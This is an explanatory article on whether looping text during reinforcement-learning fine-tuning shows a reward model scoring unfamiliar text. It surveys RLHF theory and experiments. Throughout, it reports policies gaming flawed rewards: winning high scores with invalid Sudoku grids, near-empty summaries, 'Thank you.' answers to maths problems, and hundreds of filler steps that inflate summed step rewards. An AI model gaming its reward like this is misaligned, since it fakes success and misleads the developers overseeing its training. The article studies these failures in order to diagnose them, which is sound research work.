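# Does repetitive text during reinforcement learning fine-tuning show that the reward model is extrapolating?

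## Repetitive output, reward models and what "outside the training support" means

Repetitive degeneration is a failure in which a language model repeats the same tokens, phrases or steps without adding content, often until it reaches its length limit. It sometimes appears during reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser makes the well-graded ones more probable. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives an example from the early chat models, in which the word "Javascript" and a comma repeat over and over.

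Reasoning models tend to loop in longer units. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small model called OpenThinker-3 a contest problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words. The model counted the pairings correctly, derived one trivial fact several times, and then repeated the phrase "the word is the pair sorted" without stopping.

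The two outputs look much alike, but the models that produced them were trained differently. Lambert presents the Javascript loop as a sign of over-optimisation, which is training so hard against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. OpenThinker-3 learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model, a method that uses no reward.

The right fix for repetitive output depends on its cause, and a team that misdiagnoses it can spend its whole annotation budget on a reward model that was working. If the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training data, it makes sense to collect judgments on such text and retrain the model. If the reward formula adds up credit for every step, a better reward model may not remove the incentive to repeat, and the formula has to change. If the language model would produce the loop anyway, the fix is different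 decoding settings or better imitation training. If the optimiser is unstable, the updates need to change.

### How RL fine-tuning works

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a procedure that uses two copies of this model. One copy stays frozen for the whole run and serves as the reference model. Training changes the other copy, which is called the policy.

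Each training step begins with a prompt x from a dataset. The policy samples a response y, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reward model or a fixed rule then gives the response a score r(x, y). The reference model computes how probable the same response would have been before training, and a charge for the difference reduces the score. Last comes the update, which in its simplest form is

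Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇θ log π_θ(a | s).

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, s for the text so far, a for the token the policy chose next, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability it gave that token. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇θ log π_θ(a | s) makes the token more probable. Ψ measures how good the response was, usually compared with an average response. The update raises the token's probability if Ψ is positive and lowers it if Ψ is negative. When the whole response gets a single score, Ψ is the same for every token in it. If a response containing three hundred copies of a phrase happens to score above average, the update raises the probability of the tokens in all three hundred copies.

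Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the same process as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the policy picks a special end token or reaches the length limit. In a loop that runs to the limit, the policy never picks the end token. The basic set-up does little to discourage this. They point out that, without a discount on later rewards, a correct response of 300,000 tokens earns the same reward as a correct response of 300. They also stress that the reward is the only part of the problem that is not given, so developers have to construct it from data.

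### Where the score comes from

The commonest reward model learns from pairs. An annotator, human or automatic, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a training loss:

L(φ) = −log σ( r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y_r) ).

The symbol φ stands for the reward model's weights, y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in their scores into a probability that the annotator prefers y_c. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If y_c scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, so training pushes the score of y_c above that of y_r.

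This loss depends only on differences between scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a raw score of, say, 4 has no meaning by itself. More importantly for loops, a kind of response that never appeared in any pair contributes no term to the loss. The network still scores it, but that score is a by-product of weights fitted to other text.

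For tasks with right answers, developers use other kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. In the version Lambert treats as standard, it predicts at each token the probability that the final answer will be right. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert adds that these labels indicate whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A true statement is still correct when repeated, so a model trained on these labels won't necessarily penalize the repetition.

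A verifiable reward does not use a learned scorer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave a reward of 1 if the generated answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Such a rule can be badly designed, or ignore everything before the final line, but it has no training data for an output to fall outside. If a run uses only a verifiable reward, loops in its output must therefore have some cause other than an extrapolating reward model.

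### The objective and its optimum

The charge for drifting from the reference model turns the goal of training into

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E averages over prompts x from the dataset and responses y sampled from the policy π. The policy before training is π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are improbable under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

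This objective has an exact solution, and Zhao derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt, and require that the probabilities of all responses add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help, which means that r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] must take the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

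where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. As β grows, the policy stays near the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce at all.

Because Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, it cancels when one compares two of them:

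π*(loop)/π*(good) = [π_ref(loop)/π_ref(good)] × exp( (r_loop − r_good)/β ).

Suppose a loop is a million times less probable than a good answer under the reference model. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so with β = 1 the loop must score 13.8 points higher than the good answer before the two are equally probable under the optimal policy. With β = 0.1 it needs a lead of 1.4 points, and with β = 0.001, the value Cheng and colleagues used, it needs only 0.014. Real training never computes this optimum and usually stops well short of it, so these figures show which way the reward pushes the policy, not the state of any actual run. Still, even a small scoring error can matter when β is low. The calculation is the same whatever caused the loop's high score, whether the reward model was extrapolating or had learned an error from familiar data.

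### Support, thin coverage and covariate shift

Here, the support of a reward model means the kinds of text that its training data cover. Extrapolation means scoring text outside that support, where the data do not determine the score. Support is defined by kinds of text rather than exact texts because almost every response a policy writes is new, word for word, and a reward model that could not handle new sentences would be useless.

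Zhao's general argument about what goes wrong when predicting outside the training support also applies to loops. Suppose that no training pair contains a looping response, and that two groups of annotators agree about all other text, but one likes loops and the other dislikes them. Both groups would produce the same training data, so the same training procedure would give both the same reward model. However carefully that model is fitted to the pairs, it must misjudge loops for at least one group.

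The argument proves that the training data don't determine the score for repetitive text, but not that the score will be high. A reward model might generalise from the dull or incoherent responses that annotators rejected and give loops very low scores, in which case extrapolation would protect against looping. Experiments are needed to find out how real reward models score loops.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. In RL fine-tuning, the inputs are prompts with their responses and the labels are the annotators' preferences, so problems can arise even if those preferences stay the same. Sun and van der Schaar observe that a policy learned purely from a fixed dataset cannot go beyond that dataset's support. An RL policy can, because it keeps writing new text, while a reward model trained once has learned only from the earlier text.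 Zhao calls this drift the alignment analogue of covariate shift. He defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its accuracy on the text used for the comparisons and its accuracy on the optimised policy's text.

A reward model can also give bad rewards without extrapolating. Lambert insists that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation, because the policy does get better at the score, but the score was never the same thing as user satisfaction. Zhao's own example of verbosity fits this reading fairly well. Annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, the reward model learns to use length as a predictor, and the policy starts to pad its answers. The error began with long answers that the annotators had read and preferred. If padding eventually turns into looping, this is partly due to a correlation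 learned inside the training support and partly due to its extension to text far outside it.

The boundary of the support is also blurred because a language model chooses tokens through a softmax, which gives every candidate token a probability above zero. It does this by exponentiating each token's score and dividing by the total. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, every string up to the length limit therefore has some probability. That probability can be minute. For example, a string of two hundred tokens, each with a probability of 1 per cent, has a probability of 10^(−400). Strictly speaking, no such string lies outside the support of the model that generated the training pairs. In practice, a finite dataset contains many examples of some kinds of text and few or none of others.

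A rough calculation shows how few loops a reward model might see in training. Lambert takes the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT as the foundation of the field. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts with four to nine responses each, so at least 132,000 responses. If one in ten thousand of those responses contained a loop (an invented figure), the training data would include about thirteen loops, making them rare but not absent. Those examples might teach a reward model that a single word repeated for a page is bad, but teach it almost nothing about a page of algebra that restates the same equation.

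Text that is rare in the reward model's training data may also not be rare under the reference model. Pipis and colleagues note that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as the repetition goes on. Once a loop has started, the reference model can therefore find its continuation quite probable, even if such loops are nearly absent from the reward model's training pairs.

### Measuring repetition

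Most studies count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. The repetition rate is the share of n-grams in a text that have already occurred in it, or equivalently

1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of n-grams).

The OpenThinker-3 phrase written twice, "the word is the pair sorted the word is the pair sorted", has twelve words and therefore ten 3-grams. Six of these are distinct, so the share of repeated 3-grams is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The share rises to 0.63 with three copies and 0.95 with twenty.

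In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) track repetition during RL training with a closely related measure, the n-gram repeat score. It ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more repetition. Any n-gram measure varies slightly with the choice of n. For example, the doubled phrase has eleven 2-grams, six of them distinct, so its share of repeated 2-grams is 1 − 6/11 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.4 for 3-grams.

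Cheng and colleagues instead use a suffix-overlap score, which is based on how long pairs of suffixes stay identical from their first character. A suffix is everything from some point in the text to its end. In the doubled phrase, the suffix that starts at the first "the word" and the one that starts at the second match for six words. In ordinary prose, most pairs differ almost immediately. The method doesn't require choosing n, and it responds strongly to long copied passages. Cheng and colleagues count a response as highly repetitive when its score exceeds 0.2, a threshold that does not apply to n-gram scores.

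Numbers like these depend heavily on which part of the text is measured. If two thousand words without a repeated 3-gram are followed by ten copies of the six-word phrase, the rate is about 0.03 over the whole text and 0.90 over the last sixty words. Some measures therefore use only part of the output. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), a study of training in which a student model learns from a teacher's grading of the student's responses, compresses the tail of each long response and flags those that shrink by an extreme factor. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) slides a 32-word window along the transcript and identifies the start of a loop by two consecutive windows in which at least 30 per cent of the 4-grams are repeats.

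Other definitions are much stricter. Pipis and colleagues call a response looping only if some 30-gram occurs at least twenty times. If each word counted as one token, the OpenThinker-3 phrase would need twenty-four copies in a row to qualify. A strict definition helps avoid flagging refrains, tables and computer code, which repeat for good reasons. *LZ Penalty* (2025) pairs a search for exact repeats with a language-model judge, which is instructed not to count text that is "merely repetitive". Strict definitions can also miss real repetition. In the OpenThinker-3 response, the model went over the same fact again and again before it began copying verbatim, and an n-gram count is likely to miss much of that earlier stage. A low repetition rate mostly means that the model is not stuck, and *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) warns that it does not show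 that the vocabulary is rich.

### Failures that resemble loops

Long-windedness is the easiest to confuse with looping, because both can make responses reach the length limit. *Demystifying OPD* records the share of responses cut off at the limit separately from the share with repetitive tails. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes token choices more random, largely removed loops from OpenThinker-3, but its responses were still considerably longer than those of the larger model it was trained to imitate.

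A model can also give the same answer to every prompt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates this cross-output collapse from collapse within a single output. It measures the first by counting identical responses to different inputs and the second by counting repeated 4-grams. In some runs by Cheng and colleagues, the policy learned to reply to mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", and their process reward model scored these replies highly. A two-word reply contains no 3-grams, so a measure of repeated 3-grams within each reply would not detect this collapse.

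Random gibberish is nearly the opposite of a loop, because its tokens are hard to predict and its n-grams hardly ever recur, whereas a loop soon becomes almost perfectly predictable. Yet gibberish is at least as unlike a reward model's training data as a loop is, and so are irrelevant thanks in answer to an equation. Unreliable scores outside the training support could in principle lead a policy to produce any sort of strange text, so extrapolation alone does not fully explain why the text is repetitive.

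### Four explanations, and what would count as evidence

The extrapolation explanation is that the policy has drifted to text that the reward model's training data barely cover, and that the reward model wrongly scores repetition there as good. The reward-formula explanation is that the rule for turning judgments into reward gives repeated text more reward, even if each judgment is accurate. The language-model explanation is that the model and its decoding settings produce loops with or without RL. The optimiser explanation is that the updates narrow or destabilise the policy until it can do little but repeat, for instance through entropy collapse (a fast fall in the randomness of its token choices).

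A symptom is evidence for one of these explanations only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extrapolation is the main cause in 25 per cent of failing runs, and that loops appear in 60 per cent of those runs and 50 per cent of the other failing runs. Seeing a loop then raises the probability of extrapolation from 25 to 29 per cent. A symptom that appeared in 60 per cent of the extrapolation runs but only 5 per cent of the others would raise it to 80 per cent.

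The calculation assumes that repetition in each run has one main cause, but a real run may have several. A language model may start repeating itself on its own, a reward model with little training data on such text may fail to penalise it, and the optimiser may then make it common. In that case, it is more useful to ask which change would have stopped the repetition than to look for a single cause.

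## The case that loops show a reward model scoring text it was never trained on

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, hardly any of which contain a loop, so it does not learn to give loops low scores. The optimiser keeps searching for text that scores well and eventually reaches kinds of text that the comparisons did not cover. Some scores there are far too high, and the policy learns to produce whatever is most overrated. On this view, a policy that has started to loop has probably found text that the reward model overrates because the comparisons did not cover text of that kind.

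Everything before that last sentence has good theoretical support and some experimental support. The last sentence needs more support, because a blind spot can also contain strange text that doesn't loop.

### How missing data lead to overrated text

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which the annotator preferred a to b. The loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model on this dataset is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), which does not depend on r(c). The reward model could therefore give c a score of −10 or +10 without changing the loss.

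Liu and colleagues work through the example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the policy stops producing b, no matter how the policy splits the remaining probability between a and c. One such solution gives half the probability to c, the worst response, although the reference model gave it only a tenth.

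A real reward model is more constrained than this, because its score for a loop depends on features the loop shares with ordinary text, such as length, vocabulary and grammar. Still, that score has not been checked against any data.

Even if scores on unfamiliar text are too low as often as they are too high, optimisation favours overrated responses because it keeps whatever scores well. Suppose that a policy can choose among 1,000 equally good responses. For 990 of them, which are a familiar kind of text, the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For the other ten, which are unfamiliar, the standard deviation is 1 point. All the errors are independent and average zero. The top-scoring familiar response will then be overrated by about 0.65 points, and at least one of the unfamiliar responses will beat it about 95 per cent of the time, even though they make up only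 1 per cent of the candidates.

The assumption of independent errors matters a lot for loops. If the ten unfamiliar responses are all loops, and the reward model makes the same error on each, they amount to one draw instead of ten, and the chance of a win falls to about 26 per cent. When the policy can try many kinds of strange text, selection makes it likely that some strange kind will win, but gives no reason to expect that kind to be repetitive.

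### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

This reasoning is older than the reward models that now train chatbots. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s. It updates the estimate by the rule

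Q(s, a) ← r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that came next, and γ discounts later rewards. The record supplies r and s′. The maximum, however, runs over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* that the value estimate for an action missing from the recorded data can be arbitrarily bad. Taking the maximum over actions picks out estimates that are too high, and the update then carries them into the values of earlier states. An agent that could explore would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent gets no such correction.

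Language makes the problem worse because there are so many actions. Their chatbots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. If all 20,000 words were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would be about 0.4 too high. With new errors at each word and no discounting, the overestimate would add up to about 12 over a 30-word reply.

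The same group had tested the idea a year earlier in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They computed rewards from signs that the user was enjoying the chat, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer messages, and added a reward for asking questions. Then they trained new chatbots on this fixed dataset. The plain version, Batch Q, had no penalty for drifting from the pre-trained language model. When a user opened with a greeting, it replied "you want to talk to me?... you want", and two turns later "you are so good for you... you are so good".

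Their remedy, KL-control, charged the policy for diverging from the pre-trained model, much as the KL penalty does today. The resulting chatbot wrote mostly plausible sentences in a cheerful, polite tone. In 2020 the group repeated the comparison with 45,179 pairs. In both years paid raters chatted with the bots and scored them on a seven-point scale, with these averages:

| Training method | Fluency, 2019 | Diversity, 2019 | Fluency, 2020 | Diversity, 2020 |
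|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, no RL | not listed | not listed | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Batch Q | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| Batch-constrained Q | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.49 | 3.22 |
| KL-control Q | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 2.65 |

KL-control clearly helped with diversity in both years. But the experiments are weaker evidence about reward models than they first appear, because it was the Q-value estimate that extrapolated, while the rewards came from fixed formulas applied to real conversations. The analogy with a modern reward model is still fair in the respect that matters most. An RL policy today can try new text, but the same frozen reward model scores it, so no human judgment corrects an overestimate.

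It is also unclear whether extrapolation caused the repetition. In 2019, Batch Q produced a question at every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, as would be expected from the reward for questions alone. Batch-constrained Q draws candidate words from the pre-trained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Jaques and colleagues believe that its Q-values had also become unrealistic for ordinary language, yet its output was so varied that it was nearly random. Similarly bad estimates therefore led to either repetition or gibberish, depending on the rule for choosing words.

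The bots with KL-control also repeated themselves more than the pre-trained model did. One wrote "i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people". Jaques and colleagues suggest a different cause for this repetition, which is that with so little data the policies narrowed to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Those conversations were in the record, so if they are right, this repetition did not come from extrapolation.

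### Pang and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) provides the most direct test. The researchers counted how much repetitive text the reward model's training data contained, measured how the model scored repetitive output, and tracked repetition during RL. Like those in the dialogue work, the models are now dated, since the researchers deliberately used small specialised networks instead of large language models.

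One experiment used Sudoku, where anyone can check whether an answer is correct. The generator received the first part of a grid as a sequence of numbers and completed it. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the full grid was valid. The classifier was trained on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in 1, and was 96.5 per cent accurate on held-out grids of this kind. It wrongly classified as valid 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, compared with 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. During RL, the average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10 per cent of the completed grids were valid.

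This experiment is a very clear demonstration of extrapolation. The classifier's accuracy inside the support did not predict its behaviour outside it, and training rewarded the resulting errors. However, the experiment had nothing to do with loops, and the missing grids were left out deliberately.

The experiment on a real task used German-to-English translation. The reward was BLEURT, a learned metric fitted to expert ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations had a 3-gram repetition rate above 0.4, and only about 0.01 per cent were longer than 180 tokens. RL training worked as measured by BLEURT, raising the average test-set score from 63.9 to 65.5.

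Pang and colleagues then looked at translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens. Over the first 45,000 training steps, translations with a repetition rate above 0.4 had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and those with a rate below 0.2 averaged 42.3. As training continued, BLEURT scores and repetition on these long sentences rose together. Human reference translations of similar sources had a repetition rate of 0.12. One sample translation, with a rate of 0.397, starts as a list of fictional orphans and then repeats "and then, you know," over and over. Runs with a large β had the same problem.

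A reward model that had seen almost no repetitive translations failed to penalize them, and a policy trained on its scores became repetitive. This result fits most of the extrapolation explanation in a real system, but several details weaken the evidence.

Long translations were as rare in BLEURT's training data as repetitive ones, so both groups in the comparison fell outside the range of that data. The result shows that BLEURT could not distinguish repetitive long translations from ordinary long ones, but not how it would score a short repetitive translation against a short clean one, where only the repetition would be new.

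The difference of 0.4 points is also small. BLEURT's raw scores run roughly from 0 to 1, so the published averages look like raw scores multiplied by 100. If training used raw scores, the repetitive translations scored only 0.004 higher. With β = 0.05, the value that gave the best validation score, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a repetitive translation by e^(0.004/0.05), or about 1.08, which is almost no change. If training used the multiplied scores instead, the factor would be e^8, or nearly 3,000. The averages also pool different source sentences, so for any single sentence a repetitive translation might score lower.

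It would help to repeat the run with the same translation model and a version of BLEURT trained on enough repetitive translations to score them lower. If repetition still rose, the lack of such translations in BLEURT's original training data could not be the whole cause.

Another of their Sudoku experiments, designed for a different purpose, comes close to that comparison. In the classifier's training data, 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids repeated a number among their last nine, which gave plenty of evidence that such repetition was bad. The classifier gave an average reward of 0.67 to outputs with this flaw and 0.98 to incorrect outputs without it. In the first 1,500 steps of RL, only about 9 per cent of the outputs had a repeat. The policy exploited the classifier in another way, and 93 per cent of its outputs without a repeat were still wrong. A repeated digit in a Sudoku is very different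 from a loop, but the result fits the idea that covering a flaw in the training data deters the policy from producing it.

### The same cause, other symptoms

In AgreeSum, another of their real tasks, a system reads several news articles and writes a summary that every article supports. The reward was a classifier's judgment of whether the summary was faithful, and the shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long. After RL, more than 90 per cent of the summaries were two tokens or fewer. Like the translation model, the policy had left the support of its reward model's training data, but unlike that model, it produced almost no text.

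An engineer who took loops as the sign of extrapolation would miss this failure completely.

Repetition can also arise from errors that the reward model learned from its training data. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for each word, based on whether experts had marked the word as an error. Experts had marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses as correct, because an ellipsis is seldom what makes a translation wrong. During RL, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct", and one translation used the phrase "have been able to conduct" twice in one sentence.

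The word "conduct" made up only 0.01 per cent of the tokens in the annotated data, so it was about as rare as repetitive translations were in BLEURT's data. But "conduct" had labels, about 95 per cent of them favourable, and the reward model learned them correctly, while repetitive translations had too few labels to learn from. Annotating more strange text would address that shortage but might not help with "conduct", because annotators would still mark the word as correct wherever it was correct.

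### Why accuracy tests can miss the problem

Since these experiments, theorists have worked out how errors on rare text can grow during RL. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume that true and predicted rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √L.

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of text it was trained on. C is a coverage coefficient, equal to √(1 + χ²), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of text has moved from the training distribution. If the two distributions are the same, C is 1. It grows quickly when the policy often produces text that was rare in training.

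BLEURT's figures give a feel for the size of this. Divide all translations into repetitive and ordinary ones, and suppose that the mix of texts within each group stays fixed. If a fraction p of the training data and a fraction q of the policy's output are repetitive, then

C² = q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p).

With p = 58/247,157, C is about 6.6 when a tenth of the policy's output is repetitive and about 33 when half is.

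A reward model could be perfect on ordinary translations but give every repetitive one a score of 1 when it deserves 0. Its root-mean-square error on the training distribution, √L, would be only 0.015, too small to notice in a routine accuracy test. Once half of the policy's output is repetitive, the theorem allows an error of 33 × 0.015, or about 0.5, which is the error this reward model would make. However, the theorem doesn't determine the direction of the error. A reward model that gave every repetitive translation 0 when it deserved 1 would have the same L and C, but it would drive repetition out of the policy's output.

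The bound also requires the training distribution to give some probability to everything the policy generates. If loops have zero probability under that distribution, C is infinite and the theorem places no limit on the error.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, examine the same shift from the optimiser's side. Under the optimal policy, a response overrated by 0.5 points becomes about 150 times more probable, relative to the others, when β is 0.1. A small average error on the reference model's text therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. Their setting is simplified: inputs are random vectors, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. In one of their bounds, for a reward with an ordinary quadratic peak, the factor multiplying the network's approximation error grows as β^(−1.75), so lowering β tenfold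 multiplies that factor by about 56. It is unknown how much of this carries over to language, but the trend agrees with the older practical advice not to set β too low.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that even an unlimited number of comparisons of ordinary text might not solve the problem. A network that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to be more accurate on some text than on other text. Training on the starting model's responses makes it most accurate on those, but the policy will later write different ones. Ackermann and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the old comparisons towards text that the current policy would be likely to write, which required no new labels. On a summarisation task, a small model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 to 73.6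 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model.

That is a substantial gain, but not all of it comes from a better reward model. The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty from the original model to the latest policy. In a separate single run, changing the anchor while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. The old reward model was evidently still useful some way beyond the text it was trained on. Reweighting can give 58 repetitive examples more influence, but it can't help with loops if the reward model's training data contains no repetitive examples.

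Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less accurate reward models are outside the support of their training data. They trained a network to predict the next token in that data and called a response unsupported if it contained any token to which the network gave almost no probability. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment. When a response was paired with the starting model's response to the same prompt, the smaller reward model picked the better one 75.91 per cent of the time for supported responses and 58.10 per cent for unsupported ones, where chance is 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses grew during RL. When Dai and colleagues gave unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, the larger model's scores kept rising, whereas under most of the other methods they eventually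 fell.

This is the best modern evidence that extrapolation does real damage in RL fine-tuning, but it may reveal little about loops. The test for support works one token at a time, and Pipis and colleagues observed that language models grow more confident in a repetition as it continues. A network trained to predict tokens could therefore assign a very high probability to the two-hundredth copy of a phrase. The response would then pass as supported even if no annotator had ever seen anything like it.

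There is also evidence that over-optimisation can happen without a reward model scoring new text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its quality rose and then fell, as it does in ordinary RL. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. They attribute the over-optimisation to the comparisons leaving the policy underdetermined, which is the same gap that Liu and colleagues illustrate with three responses. So the gap in the data seems to matter whether or not a separate reward model fills it with bad scores.

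### A missing brake and a missing push

BLEURT's insensitivity to repetition explains why training did not remove it, but not why training increased it. If repetitive and ordinary translations earn the same reward, the reward does not push the policy from one toward the other, so something else must have caused the increase. Pang and colleagues note that models trained by ordinary imitation can give repetitive text a high probability, which is one possible cause.

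A defender of the extrapolation explanation can reply that a reward model can cause loops by failing to penalize them, even if it doesn't reward them. If the language model already tends to loop, the reward model has to discourage it, and a reward model with no data on loops cannot do that. This reply has some force. On BLEURT's raw scale, again with β = 0.05, scoring repetitive translations 0.2 lower would have made them about 55 times less likely relative to ordinary ones under the optimal policy. On this account, the gap in the data is a cause of the loops because filling it would have prevented most of them.

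This seems right, but it weakens the case for extrapolation. On this account, the loops began somewhere else, and extrapolation is one of several ways a penalty for repetition can be missing. A verifiable reward that checks only the final answer also lacks this penalty, as does imitation training of the kind that produced OpenThinker-3.

A stronger reply would also explain what pushes the policy toward repetition. The natural explanation is that the preference for length that Zhao describes extends to answers far longer than any in the comparisons. A policy that runs out of useful content can still reach such lengths by repeating itself. Rafailov and colleagues found that in DPO a policy's preferences follow length more closely when the model is small or the KL constraint is tight, and they suggest that models with limited capacity extrapolate along simple features. A preference for shortness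 could have produced the empty AgreeSum summaries in the same way, because a shorter summary contains fewer claims that an article might fail to support.

If this is how extrapolation produces loops, it should do so mainly where the reward model favours length, and the scores should keep rising as a phrase is repeated. There is little sign that BLEURT favours length. Its average scores for long sentences were in the low forties, against 65.5 for the whole test set, although long sentences are also harder to translate.

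## The case that the reward formula itself pays for repetition

The reward formula can encourage repetition even when the reward model does not. Most training runs adjust the reward model's output by adding up scores for separate steps, adding a bonus for length, or turning a probability into a score. These calculations can give a repetitive response a higher reward than a good one, even if no single score is badly wrong.

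Process rewards are the simplest case. Suppose a process reward model gives every reasoning step a score between 0 and 1, and the total reward is the sum of those scores. A useless step that correctly receives a low score of 0.1 still adds 0.1 to the total, so the policy can increase its reward by adding more such steps until it reaches the length limit.

The reward formula can't explain every loop, since OpenThinker-3 looped without any reward. But when a formula does reward repetition, an engineer can often show this with simple arithmetic before training starts.

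### Summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, to solve mathematics problems. Their optimiser was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. One run rewarded only correct final answers. Another also added up a process reward model's scores for the separate steps, so that, leaving aside the KL penalty, the reward was

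R = 5 × Correct + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K).

Here, Correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, r_k is the score of the k-th step, and K is the number of steps.

Rewarding correct answers alone raised the policy's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.90 to 30.58 per cent. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent after the first of five passes through the training data, then fell further. Responses became much longer and contained many more steps.

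In one sample, most of the reward came from filler steps. The task was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response began with five steps that outlined a solution, from "Understand pattern" to "Solve", with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, which add up to 4.78. It then continued with steps such as "Step ready.", "Step nothing." and an emoji. The process reward model scored these fillers between 0.12 and 0.20, but the response's total reward was 146.42.

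Fillers must have supplied most of that total. At 0.13 each, about 1,090 of them would account for all the reward beyond the first five steps. Gao and colleagues print only the beginning and end of the response, so the actual number is uncertain. A correct final answer was worth 5 points, and a policy could earn as much by writing 39 fillers.

Summing also affects the steps before the fillers. PPO credits each token with the reward that follows it, so a step that leads to a thousand fillers gets credit for all of them. Ending the response cuts off those rewards, so the policy learns to avoid the end token.

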